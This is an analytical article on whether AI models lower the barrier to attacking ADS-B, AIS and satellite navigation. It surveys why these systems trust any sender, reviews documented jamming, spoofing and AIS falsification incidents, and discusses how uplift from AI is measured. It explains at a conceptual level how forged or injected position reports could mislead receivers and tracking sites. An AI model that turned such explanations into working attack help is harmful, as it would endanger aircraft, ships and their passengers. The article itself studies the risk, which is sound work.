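# Does AI make it easier to attack ADS-B, AIS and satellite navigation?

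## What ADS-B, AIS and satellite navigation are, and why they trust any sender

Aircraft and ships use three radio systems to learn where they are and to tell others. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, give a receiver its position and the time. Aircraft regularly broadcast their identity and position through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), and ships do much the same through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The designers kept all three systems open, so anyone with a suitable receiver can listen. For most of the systems' history, listeners have had no way to tell a genuine sender from an impostor. Someone with a transmitter can therefore forge messages or drown them out.

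Engineers have long known that these systems trust any sender. AI models are newer, and they can explain a technical standard or write software for someone who could have managed neither alone. This may make attacks a good deal easier if attackers have so far been held back by a lack of knowledge, but it may matter little if the obstacles have been equipment, the need to be in the right place or the fear of getting caught.

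### How a receiver finds its position

GPS has at least 24 satellites, which circle the Earth twice a day at a height of about 20,000 kilometres. Each one carries atomic clocks and broadcasts its location and the exact time. *How GPS Works*, a poster from the US government office that coordinates the system, describes how a receiver finds its distance from a satellite by multiplying the signal's speed by its travel time. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, *c*, so if a signal leaves a satellite at time *t*₁ and arrives at *t*₂, the satellite is *c*(*t*₂ − *t*₁) away. The trip takes roughly seven hundredths of a second, and a timing error of one millionth of a second puts the distance wrong by 300 metres.

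A single distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around one satellite, and further distances narrow the possibilities down. Three would do if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, so it treats the error of its own clock as one more unknown and solves, for each satellite *i*,

√((*x* − *x*ᵢ)² + (*y* − *y*ᵢ)² + (*z* − *z*ᵢ)²) = *c*(*t*₂ᵢ − *t*₁ᵢ − *b*)

where (*x*, *y*, *z*) is the receiver's position, (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, *zᵢ*) the satellite's, and *b* the amount by which the receiver's clock runs ahead. Four unknowns call for four satellites. Since the solution includes *b*, the receiver comes away with the correct time as well as its place, and this is why GNSS matters to people who never go anywhere. According to NIST's *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, an explainer from the US standards institute, laboratories use the signals to keep distant clocks in step,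 and financial traders use them to time-stamp transactions.

A satellite navigation receiver doesn't check where a signal came from when it calculates its position. It uses the satellite position and time stated in the signal as given, so if they are false, the result will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* (Clausnitzer, 2024), a briefing by a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) official, lists the reasons for concern: the signals are extremely weak when they arrive, their format is public, the civil messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated, and most devices "blindly" trust what they receive.

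### How aircraft and ships report themselves

ADS-B is "automatic" because it needs no action from the pilot, and "dependent" because the position comes from the aircraft's own navigation equipment. The older method, conventional ground radar, measures the aircraft's position independently.

In its 2010 rule, which made ADS-B equipment compulsory in much of American airspace from 2020, the FAA noted that radar loses accuracy with distance, whereas an ADS-B report is equally accurate wherever the aircraft is. The reports also arrive more often than radar updates. The gain was larger beyond the reach of radar, where controllers could now space some routes 20 nautical miles apart instead of as much as 90. Air traffic controllers are the main users, but other aircraft can also receive the broadcasts and show nearby traffic on a cockpit display, and hobbyists with receivers supply data to flight-tracking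 websites.

AIS grew out of accidents and a need to know precisely where ships were in crowded waters and bad weather, according to *How AIS works and what it does* by Eriksson and Jeon, two officials of IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation. A ship under way now transmits its position, course and speed every few seconds, and its name, cargo and destination less often. Nearby ships use the reports to avoid collisions, ports use them to organise traffic, and rescue services and accident investigators use them too. Since the end of 2004, AIS has been legally required on every passenger ship, every ship of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic ones, according to *AIS transponders*, a page from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Eriksson and Jeon nonetheless tell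 mariners to rely mainly on radar and what they see from the window.

### Why nobody checks the sender

Authentication lets a receiver confirm that a message came from the sender it names and that nobody altered it on the way. Engineers call a protocol without this check unauthenticated, and its receivers can test only whether a message has the proper form. AIS equipment, for instance, checks the data it receives for errors. This catches messages damaged by noise, but a correctly formatted forgery passes and appears on the screen beside the real ships. Any reason to suspect it has to come from outside the message, such as from radar or somebody looking out of the window.

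The usual explanation for this openness is that everybody had to be able to read the messages. A collision-avoidance system is of little use if a Greek tanker cannot read the position of a Korean one. The FAA made the same argument in 2010, when the Department of Defense and others raised security concerns about ADS-B. It replied that encryption "would unnecessarily limit its use internationally."

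The wish to let everyone read the messages explains why they are not encrypted, but it does not explain why receivers can't verify who sent them. Encryption hides the content of a message, while a digital signature leaves it readable and adds a proof of origin that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Galileo has begun to offer something similar on its open signal. Signatures are hard to add to ADS-B and AIS because they take up room in very short messages on crowded channels, and every receiver needs a reliable list of keys for all the aircraft or ships it might meet, from every country.

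Anyone can also read AIS broadcasts, which has raised concerns. In December 2004, the month by which the last ships had to comply with the AIS requirement, IMO's safety committee condemned the publication of AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports. Ship-tracking websites are now common.

These systems trust any sender partly because of their age. AIS dates from the late 1990s, and GPS is older. Convincing transmitters were then expensive and specialised, which prevented some of the misuse that a check on the sender would otherwise have stopped. This explanation is partly a reconstruction, but it fits the FAA's reasoning in 2010. The agency concluded that ADS-B would be no easier to spoof or jam than the radar transponders already in use, and observed that such interference "very rarely" occurred with those. That record came from a time when the equipment was expensive. *New Machine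 Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) notes that software-defined radios, general-purpose radios whose functions are set by software instead of fixed circuits, have since become affordable and widely available.

Authentication is hard to add now, chiefly because the systems are worldwide, and a ship or aircraft with the new equipment must still understand all those with the old. The FAA estimated that fitting ADS-B would cost industry between $2.5 billion and $6.2 billion in the United States alone, and it gave operators nearly ten years to comply. Researchers have since proposed authenticated versions of ADS-B. One designed to work with the present system would still require significant changes to existing aircraft and air traffic systems, according to *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025), a survey of low-altitude aviation. *A Survey of Security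 Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) found no globally adopted scheme that would authenticate ADS-B, protect privacy and suit dense urban air traffic.

IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024) call for protection against tampering, so that only an authorised agent of the manufacturer can change a ship's identification number. IMO adopted the standards in December 2024. They apply to equipment installed from 2029, and sets already on board may stay under the earlier standard. The new standards secure the ship's own unit but do not give other ships a way to verify what they receive.

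Work to protect satellite navigation receivers has gone no faster. ICAO's *GNSS vulnerability* (2024), a working paper of the UN's civil aviation agency, says the agency asked two standards bodies to make future aircraft receivers more resistant to interference, or at least able to detect it. Both replied in 2015. One stressed that better resistance would be difficult to standardise, and said that even defining the threat was sensitive. The other added intentional interference and spoofing to its terms of reference, to be dealt with "to the extent practicable".

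The weakness extends beyond position reports. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that outsiders could intercept or forge the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange, because of limits in authentication, encryption and protocol design. GAO gives the example of a fraudulent message cancelling a clearance, which might delay or endanger a flight.

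### Jamming, spoofing and plain lying

*Airport GPS Disruption Best Practices*, guidance from the Aviation Cyber Initiative, a joint body of US federal agencies, notes that no common vocabulary exists because different groups classify the same event differently. The most confusing term is "spoofing", which people use both for a forged satellite signal and for a captain who broadcasts a false position. The two require different skills and remedies.

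Jamming means drowning out a radio signal so that receivers cannot use it. The victim loses information and usually notices. Authentication does not help, because there is no message left to check. Satellite signals are especially vulnerable because they are faint by the time they reach the ground.

Spoofing, which authentication is meant to prevent, means sending a false signal that receivers accept as real. According to FAA's *GPS Interference*, the minutes of the meeting at which Clausnitzer spoke, jamming stops a receiver from acquiring and tracking the satellites, while spoofing imitates them and can give the pilot false information. An attacker can also spoof ADS-B or AIS by inventing an aircraft or a ship, or by using the identity of a real one.

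In a false self-report, a ship or aircraft broadcasts wrong data about itself through its own equipment. *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), a research review, links the practice to smuggling, illegal fishing and sanctions evasion. Some crews switch the transmitter off instead. Neither practice involves an outside attacker or an extra radio, because the law already requires the ship to carry a transmitter. A signature would prove only that the false message came from that ship. A crew that enters the wrong details by mistake will also broadcast false data.

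Much satellite navigation interference is unintentional. *Recognising, mitigating and adapting to GNSS interference (jamming or spoofing)*, from the Australian aviation regulator CASA, lists radars, microwave links, solar activity, satellite communications and equipment on board the aircraft among the causes. Unintentional interference is usually local and intermittent. Deliberate interference is the growing concern, but an aircraft can lose its satellite fix without being attacked.

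False data can also reach the public without any radio signal. Tracking websites collect reports over the internet from many receivers, and Levy and colleagues point out that many ship-tracking sites accept feeds that nobody authenticates. Someone who adds invented reports to such a feed can make a ship appear on a map seen around the world, while crews in that area receive no false messages and see nothing unusual. The false map can mislead journalists, traders or governments, but it is not evidence that anyone can attack AIS by radio.

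### One fault, many wrong reports

ADS-B and AIS normally take their positions from GNSS, so a fault in the satellite signal spreads to them even if nobody has attacked them.

Suppose a cargo ship is anchored two miles off a harbour while somebody on shore sends false GPS signals to confuse drones. The FAA's briefing gave this as the presumed main purpose of the spoofing and jamming it described. The ship's receiver accepts the false signals and calculates a position five miles up the coast. Its AIS unit, working as designed, broadcasts that position, so the harbour office, other ships and tracking websites all show the ship in the wrong place. Other ships anchored nearby may appear in the wrong place too. Nobody has tampered with AIS, and every message came from the ship it names, so a digital signature on each would still be valid. The harbour's radar, which does not use GPS to find the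 ship, still shows it at anchor.

Someone who sees only the map cannot easily tell this from a dozen captains lying, or from a forger at work on AIS itself.

Aircraft also depend on satellite positions. The *Safety Risk Assessment* from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists flight management computers, terrain warnings and ADS-B reports among the functions that need them. Interference can degrade or disable ADS-B, according to the FAA guidance described in AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. An aircraft may therefore lose track of its own position and the ability to report it at the same time.

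Several commenters on the FAA's rule objected to using one source for both navigation and surveillance, and asked what would happen to a pilot who lost GPS in cloud. The FAA accepted the risk, reasoning that each function had an independent backup. It decided that the backup for surveillance could not rely on satellites, so it kept a reduced network of radars. It also expected the loss of position information to be rare, but interference around conflict zones has since made it much more common.

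## Documented interference with aircraft and ships

Interference with satellite navigation now affects airline flights every day, mostly near wars. Published counts vary widely because some organisations count reports from pilots and airlines, while others search aircraft broadcasts for signs of interference.

### How often it happens

An ICAO regional safety report gives a total of 36,253 GPS interference events from January 2023 through September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). Of these, 25,756 were reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing. That is 0.77 events per 1,000 flights overall.

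A separate workgroup estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing from 15 July to 15 August 2024, nearly four times the number of ICAO's spoofing reports for 21 months. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and controllers, convened a GPS Spoofing Workgroup that summer, although EconoTimes also credits the workgroup behind the estimate to ICAO.

Airlines' records also suggest that reports capture only a small part of the problem. In the FAA briefing, Clausnitzer reported about 150,000 losses of GPS in roughly 5 million flights by 209 airlines between June 2022 and June 2023, mostly before spoofing became widespread. This is 30 per 1,000 flights, nearly forty times ICAO's rate. Some of those losses will have had causes other than interference, such as a faulty receiver, so the true gap is probably smaller. The highest rate the briefing charted from Europe's shared database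 of aviation reports was about 1.2 incidents per 1,000 flights, which is close to ICAO's.

The growth figures also need care. EconoTimes says jamming reports rose 58% and spoofing reports 375%, and that the spoofing *rate* rose 500% over the same 21 months. The rate could have risen that much more than the count only if the number of flights had fallen by about a fifth, but air traffic was growing, so the two percentages must compare different periods. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has also published a figure of 500%, but for January to August 2024. IATA, whose members supply much of the industry's data, put the rise in GPS signal losses between 2021 and 2024 at 220%.

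In *Navigating Turbulence*, Felux, Lenders and colleagues (2025) searched a year of ADS-B broadcasts for aircraft reporting impossible positions. They found between 1,000 and 1,500 spoofed flights a day from about May 2024, which agrees with the workgroup's findings. Around September, the number fell below 500 a day. Extending ICAO's trend past its last month would therefore overestimate the number of spoofed flights, at least for the rest of 2024.

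Felux and colleagues attribute the fall in spoofed flights mainly to two places with heavy air traffic, the Middle East and the Black Sea. In the Middle East, a spoofer that had run almost all day, every day, over the summer began to operate only occasionally. The number of spoofed flights reflects the burden on airlines fairly well, but it is a poor measure of how many people are carrying out attacks. It depends heavily on a few transmitters and on how many aircraft pass them, so it could double without any new attackers.

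### Near the wars

Felux and colleagues write that pilots had long encountered jamming near conflicts, in a few known areas. Widespread spoofing of airliners began in the autumn of 2023, and in 2024 Felux and colleagues found clusters around the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean and the border between India and Pakistan. Spoofing around Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave on the Baltic, started in late November 2024. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), a blog post by the US audit office GAO, reports that the FAA's list of places where attacks are increasing also includes Southeast Asia.

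Few of these cases have a proven culprit, but some have considerable evidence. Ukraine's armed forces destroyed an oil platform in the Black Sea in August 2024, and a Ukrainian spokesperson said it had housed a spoofer that endangered civil navigation. The spoofing pattern in the area then changed and fewer aircraft were affected, which is consistent with the claim. Some aircraft were still affected because other transmitters kept operating.

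Most airliners have been good at detecting and rejecting false positions, and Felux and colleagues found that large departures from the planned route were very rare. Interference can still have serious effects. One business jet reportedly came close to entering Iranian airspace without clearance. Other crews have received false warnings that they were about to hit the ground, and a pilot who hears enough of these may react slowly to a real one. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that in July 2024 a Boeing 787 lost its GPS signal, several instruments then malfunctioned, and the crew abandoned two landings, one of them at a height of 50 feet.

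Spoofing can also impair an aircraft's navigation after it leaves the signal's range. Felux and colleagues followed 397 flights from Europe to America that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea in the summer of 2024. A tenth were still broadcasting that their navigation performance was severely reduced when they reached the ocean, thousands of kilometres from the transmitter. Some equipment apparently cannot recover without a restart.

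Interference can stop airline flights to an airport without endangering any particular flight. In spring 2024 it made the satellite-based approaches to Tartu, Estonia, unusable, and commercial flights stopped for weeks until the airport had an approach that relied on ground beacons. The Estonian government said the source was in Russia. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) lists rerouting and diversions among the effects airlines have experienced.

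### The North Sea and the Baltic, November 2026

At about six in the evening on 9 November 2026, aircraft over the North Sea, the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany began to lose GPS. The disturbance lasted some 20 minutes and affected more than 140 aircraft, according to *140 fly ramt af jamming* (Martinsen, 2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T. Seven of them had navigation problems while landing at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and air traffic controllers guided them down safely. *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that a KLM crew told controllers both its GPS systems had failed. The disturbance was the second large jamming event in Dutch airspace that year.

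There is a fair amount of evidence about the source, but it is circumstantial. The data analyst John Wiseman traced the interference to the sea north of the Dutch island of Texel. According to Dagblad010's *Gps-signaal van tientallen vliegtuigen bij Schiphol verstoord* (2026), he placed the source at around sea level, possibly on a ship. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the area, and three of them, under EU sanctions over arms transports, were sailing in convoy with a naval escort. HEXBIRD, a group that analyses aviation data, put the centre of the disturbance in the North Sea between Denmark and Britain, and Martinsen reports that the Russian warship was there at the time.

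Dutch air traffic control called deliberate jamming plausible but did not say who was responsible. *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), published by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, described the event as a Russian attack on NATO countries. The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Gore-Langton states that there is no proof against the ships, and the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure is investigating. A warship near the estimated source of a signal is a strong lead, but the estimate has a margin of error, and there were other ships in the area.

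Less than two weeks later, on the weekend of 21 and 22 November, there was extensive jamming over Stockholm and its main airport, Arlanda, according to flight data reported by Andersen (2026) in *Usædvanligt syn*. Receivers also had trouble around the island of Gotland, the Åland Islands, Helsinki and Tallinn. Interference over the Baltic has been common for years, but it has seldom been so strong near Stockholm. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that a Finnair flight approaching the Finnish city of Kuopio had to climb away because of interference, then landed on time from another direction.

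The Swedish Transport Agency saw no sign of a natural cause such as a solar storm, but it declined to accuse a foreign state without concrete evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Finnish, Swedish and Danish broadcasts. Johannes Riber, a Danish naval officer and military researcher, suspected Russia and interpreted the interference as a show of strength towards Sweden and its neighbours. That same weekend, drones attacked the Russian cargo ship *Sparta II* in the Gulf of Finland. Jamming is a common defence against drones, so the interference may have been meant to protect against them, with the disruption to airliners a side effect. Either motive would suggest Russian involvement, but neither is evidence of where the signal came from.

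An analyst cited by Katola thinks the Stockholm jamming came from a ship in the Baltic with its AIS tracker switched off. HEXBIRD's *GPS jamming reached Stockholm on 21 and 22 November 2026 (visual brief)* (2026) shows maps of the likely source beside satellite radar images, which can reveal ships that do not broadcast. If the analyst is right, AIS alone would not have helped find the ship.

### Denver and Dallas, 2022

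The two best-known American cases took place far from any war. GAO describes the Denver case as a jamming attack and the Dallas case as a spoofing attack. Other official accounts contradict GAO on Denver and give little support to its description of Dallas.

In January 2022, pilots near Denver's airport began to report unreliable GPS. The interference lasted 33 hours and injured no one. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Interference* (2022), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a transmitter "errantly broadcasting" in the GPS frequency. The signal affected GPS up to about 50 nautical miles away on the ground and about 230 nautical miles away for aircraft at high altitude. It also disrupted rail traffic and communications towers, although many systems had backup clocks and were little affected. Staff from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which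 regulates the American airwaves, found the transmitter and had it shut down.

CISA states that investigators identified an emitter that was transmitting unintentionally, but it does not name the operator. Journal of Cyber Policy's *GPS Disruptions in Aviation Show Importance of Backups* says that the signal came from a government installation, but CISA does not say this, and the article is weak evidence for it. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, also attributes the disruption to an unauthorised transmitter in its summary of new FAA guidance. The word "attacked" in GAO's post is therefore very probably a mistake.

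On 17 October 2022 the FAA warned pilots of unreliable GPS around Dallas Fort Worth, one of the busiest US airports, but nobody found a transmitter. Controllers sent aircraft along older routes, and the airport closed a runway for a time. The Wall Street Journal reported that some planes went off course and that one came too close to another on final approach, a minor violation of the separation rules. GAO counts more than 230 delayed departures, but London Economics' *GNSS disruption in major US airports* (2024) found no quantifiable effect at either Dallas or Denver. Both could be right if the delays were no more than a large airport has on an ordinary bad day.

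Sources disagree about how long the GPS disruption around Dallas lasted. Officials told a federal advisory board in November 2022 that it had lasted 44 hours and "self-resolved", according to RNTF's *FAA Warns Airline Pilots as GPS Signals Disrupted Around Dallas* (2022). Researchers at Stanford later concluded that the interference lasted 24 hours and that the air traffic system needed another 20 hours to recover. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, reports more than three days of disruption to traffic. Most of the disagreement arises because some figures cover only the interference and others include its effects on air traffic.

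The dispute over spoofing is harder to settle. The FAA said it was looking into possible *jamming* and had found "no evidence of intentional interference" (Levin and Schlangenstein, 2022, *Dallas Air Traffic Rerouted as FAA Probes Faulty GPS Signals*). After the signal returned, it said again that it had found no such evidence (AviationPros, 2022, *Runway Now Open at DFW Airport After Faulty GPS Signal*). In April 2024, FAA minutes named Denver and Dallas as the country's two major incidents without calling either of them spoofing. In September 2024, the agency told The Wall Street Journal that it knew of no spoofing events in the United States.

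GAO may have seen evidence that is not public, since its auditors worked from the FAA's internal vulnerability assessments. However, its post gives no evidence of spoofing and is probably wrong about Denver. RNTF, which seldom plays down threats, called the interference in both cities "(presumably) unintentional" in *GPS Disruption at Airports* (2026). The public evidence does not establish the origin of the Dallas interference or whether it involved spoofing.

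### Ships

Interference has also affected ships, which can run aground in narrow waters if their position is wrong. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and the maritime data company Windward judged that GPS jamming had probably caused it. On 17 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided off the United Arab Emirates. Two days earlier, AIS had shown the *Front Eagle* on dry land in Iran, a typical effect of false or missing satellite positions.

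The Emirati energy ministry nevertheless blamed the collision on a navigational misjudgment by one of the ships. Interference could still have contributed. Mariners are supposed to use radar and keep a visual lookout whether or not GPS is reliable, so an investigator can fault a crew even where interference made its job harder. But a collision in a jammed area is not necessarily caused by jamming. The same caution applies to the *MSC Antonia*, where the finding came from a company that sells ship-tracking analysis.

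Some ship operators falsify their own ships' positions, for a different purpose. In the weeks before American forces seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela in December 2025, it broadcast positions off Guyana. Satellite images were enough to expose the deception, because they showed the ship at a Venezuelan oil terminal. The operator's likely reason was sanctions.

People can also forge reports about ships that belong to others. In June 2021 AIS data showed two NATO warships, the British *Defender* and the Dutch *Evertsen*, sailing from Odesa towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but harbour webcams showed both still in port. The forger has not been publicly identified, and it is unclear whether they used a radio or the simpler method of sending invented reports to ship-tracking websites over the internet. Either way, the false tracks could have served as a pretext for accusations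 against NATO.

### Forged aircraft

Forged ADS-B would be the equivalent in the air. The Department of Defense raised concerns about it in 2010, and GAO has warned about forged text messages, but both were describing what could happen. The past American events in GAO's post, at Newark, Denver and Dallas, all involved GPS, as did both major incidents in the FAA minutes.

GNSS spoofing causes ADS-B to carry many false positions, but the messages themselves are genuine. The large counts of these positions do not measure forged aircraft, because their compilers were looking for something else. Felux and colleagues, for example, removed noise by keeping only false locations that several aircraft reported, which would also have removed a single invented aircraft.

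Interference with satellite navigation affects thousands of aircraft, but there is no comparable public record of forged ADS-B misleading air traffic control. Such forgery is probably much rarer, though these figures don't show by how much. One reason may be that it is less useful to an attacker, since a state that wants to stop drones needs to disrupt their navigation and has no use for fake airliners.

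### Who did it

The cases look different once they are sorted by actor instead of by place.

| Actor | Cases | Strength of the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Spoofing and jamming around war zones; American military jamming exercises; suspected in the North Sea and the Baltic in November 2026 | Firm for the exercises, good for the war zones as a whole, circumstantial for November 2026 |
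| Ships' operators | False positions to hide port calls and cargo, as with the *Skipper* | Good where satellite images contradict the broadcast |
| Private persons | A truck driver near Newark Airport in 2012 | Firm |
| Unknown | Dallas in 2022; the phantom warships of 2021 | None |

The Denver case fits none of the four rows because its operator is unnamed and did not intend to interfere with anyone. It might belong in a fifth row for accidents.

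Armed forces account for most of the harm. They also interfere with civil aircraft in their own countries during training and testing. According to *GNSS Interference* (2026), by the pilot-training company FlightSafety, the FAA regards military testing as the most common cause of interference in the United States. On 14 May 2026 a small twin-engined aircraft crashed fatally on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the American military was jamming GPS in the area. The accident investigators' preliminary report does not establish whether the jamming contributed.

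Private individuals appear in the record mostly as nuisances. GAO says the Newark driver disrupted the airport's GPS by accident. CISA describes a wider habit among drivers of carrying jammers so that their employers cannot track them, which the FCC treats as an offence. These drivers have no interest in aircraft, and they need no help from an AI model because the jammers they buy already do everything they want.

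The same is largely true of the other identified actors. A navy has its own specialists and transmitters, and the law requires a sanctioned tanker to carry an AIS set. AI would matter most to an outsider who wants to attack but lacks the skill, and nobody in the table clearly fits that description. Such people may be rare, they may fail, or they may be among the unidentified actors.

### Whether AI played a part

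CISA does not mention AI in its account of the Denver interference, nor do Martinsen and Gore-Langton in theirs of the North Sea or GAO in its account of threats to American air traffic. The dates of the Denver and Dallas events nearly rule out its use. Both took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and few people outside the field had used a language model by then.

Widespread spoofing of airliners began about a year after ChatGPT's release, but the wars explain it much better than AI does. The spoofing clustered around the wars, came from transmitters that ran for months, and rose and fell with military events such as the strike on the platform. An influx of amateurs isn't needed to explain this pattern.

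For the remaining cases, the absence of any mention of AI is weak evidence that it played no part. Investigators look for a transmitter. Receivers can record what arrived and when, and several together can show roughly where it came from, but the signal would be the same whether its sender learned to make it from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot. To find out which, an investigator would have to identify the sender and examine their computer or chat history. At Dallas, investigators never identified anyone. If the sender in the North Sea was a warship, no foreign investigator will get to examine its crew's computers.

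AI companies could in principle notice when people seek help with such attacks, because they can see what people ask the models they host, but they can't see what someone asks a downloaded model on a private machine. Counts of disturbed flights also leave out failed attempts, such as when a model helps someone partway but the person gives up or transmits something that no receiver accepts. Short events may go unnoticed as well, because the FAA generally investigates only after someone reports a problem.

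Better evidence that AI makes these attacks easier would be a rise in brief, unexplained events far from any war, and especially a few arrests of people with no background in radio. At least one such event has been detected. According to RNTF, the monitoring service GPSwise detected two minutes of spoofing that affected 12 aircraft near Dallas, some time after the 2022 incident. The detection alone cannot show whether the source might have been an amateur with a new tool, a careless engineer with a test signal, or a military unit on exercise.

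## What it means for AI to lower a barrier

An AI model lowers a barrier if someone can do with it what they could not have done without it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 on how this might happen with biological and chemical weapons. By combining public information and tailoring advice to a purpose, AI systems can "lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm". Whether AI does the same for attacks on radio navigation depends on what people could do without it and what an attack requires besides expertise.

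### Uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than without it. The person without the model still has search engines and books, and perhaps colleagues to ask. A model that only repeats what a textbook explains equally well therefore gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for a similar comparison involving models that anyone can download. They add that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack.

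Researchers cannot observe the same person learning a skill both with and without a model, because the person cannot unlearn the skill and start again. An uplift study instead assigns volunteers at random to work with or without the model. If the groups are large enough, differences between the volunteers roughly even out, and the researchers can attribute the remaining gap between the groups' results to the model.

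It is harder to decide what the group without AI may use. In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), that group could use search engines, databases and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums. The researchers blocked AI tools, including search engines' AI summaries, and did not let participants post questions or ask anyone for help. Banning help from other people probably exaggerates the uplift for someone with knowledgeable friends. The measured uplift may be about right for someone planning a crime, since asking an engineer how to mislead aircraft could attract attention.

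The measured uplift also depends on how long the test runs. If someone could learn a technique in a year from books or in a month with a model, a three-month test would show a large uplift, but a two-year test would show none unless the person using books gave up.

Some evaluators compare a new model with older models instead of with the web. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against relying on this comparison alone, because the baseline rises with every release. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous model, no single increase would look serious, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.6.

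Organisations also use "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper from RAND, an American research institute, uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute focuses on harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the term but has applied it to improvements between versions of a model. Comparing two versions does not show what a person could have done with a library. The definition matters because some AI companies tie their safety measures to uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's threshold of "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" and notes that the developer does not define "material".

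*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI. The score for the AI alone matters because a system that can do the whole job unaided gives a novice the same result as an expert.

### Capability, throughput and the number who try

AI could increase the number of attacks in several ways. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on software attacks, distinguishes two of them. Capability uplift lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, while throughput uplift increases the speed and scale of attacks.

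Suppose ten people in a country can forge AIS messages and each does so once a year. If AI gives twenty more people the skill and they forge at the same rate, there will be thirty forgeries a year. There will also be thirty if AI instead lets the original ten work three times as fast. Police would be looking for thirty people in the first case but only ten in the second, and each of those ten would have left three times as many traces.

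AI can lead more people to attempt an attack without making any of them better at it. For example, a chatbot may persuade someone to try a difficult attack by making it sound simple. Even an inept radio transmission can do harm, as when the truck driver near Newark disrupted an airport's GPS without meaning to.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, measure "volume uplift", which combines the number of attackers with the number of attempts each one makes:

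volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

For radio attacks, it is better to consider the number of attackers separately from how often each one attacks. Someone may accept the risk of arrest once but not ten times, so AI could bring in more attackers without making any of them attack more often.

Experiments cannot always separate AI's effect on people's ability to attack from its effect on their willingness. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a RAND trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue.

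### The argument in three premises

The case for expecting AI to cause more attacks on ADS-B, AIS and satellite navigation goes as follows:

1. Lack of knowledge stops many would-be attackers.
2. AI models supply that knowledge.
3. Would-be attackers who gain the knowledge can meet the other requirements.

Therefore AI raises the number of successful attacks.

If people who already know how to attack these systems almost never do, that would count against the claim that ignorance is what stops everyone else. Radio engineers and experienced amateurs could presumably learn to forge a position report, and if hardly any of them forge one, the obstacle may be lack of motive or fear of punishment. But engineers have careers to lose and may differ in other ways from people who want to cause harm, so this would not settle the matter. Failed plots would be better evidence, though they seldom reach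 the public record. If court files showed that plotters usually understood the technique and gave up over cost or risk, the claim would be wrong, at least for people like them.

To refute the claim that AI supplies the knowledge, researchers would need an uplift study on radio tasks in which people with a model did no better than people with search engines and books. The study would have to be large enough to distinguish no effect from a considerable one. The RAND trial's results are compatible with both. Novices with AI completed the easiest sequence of hacking tasks 18 percentage points more often than novices without it, but the estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant.

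A negative result would also go out of date. Less than a month after the report on that trial, some of the same researchers published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that AI as of April 2026 made hacking far more widely available than the 2025 models had. But hacking takes place on computers, so neither RAND study shows how much AI helps someone who also has to make a transmitter work.

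The claim about the other requirements would be false if people with the knowledge to attack often failed for other reasons. They might be unable to get the equipment or reach a suitable place, the police might find them, or the receivers and crews they target might reject the false signal. One obstacle that stopped nearly everyone would be enough. The claim could also be true of disruption but false of crashes. Interference has stopped flights to Tartu for weeks, but airliners have mostly detected and rejected false positions, so someone who wants to send one off course will probably fail.

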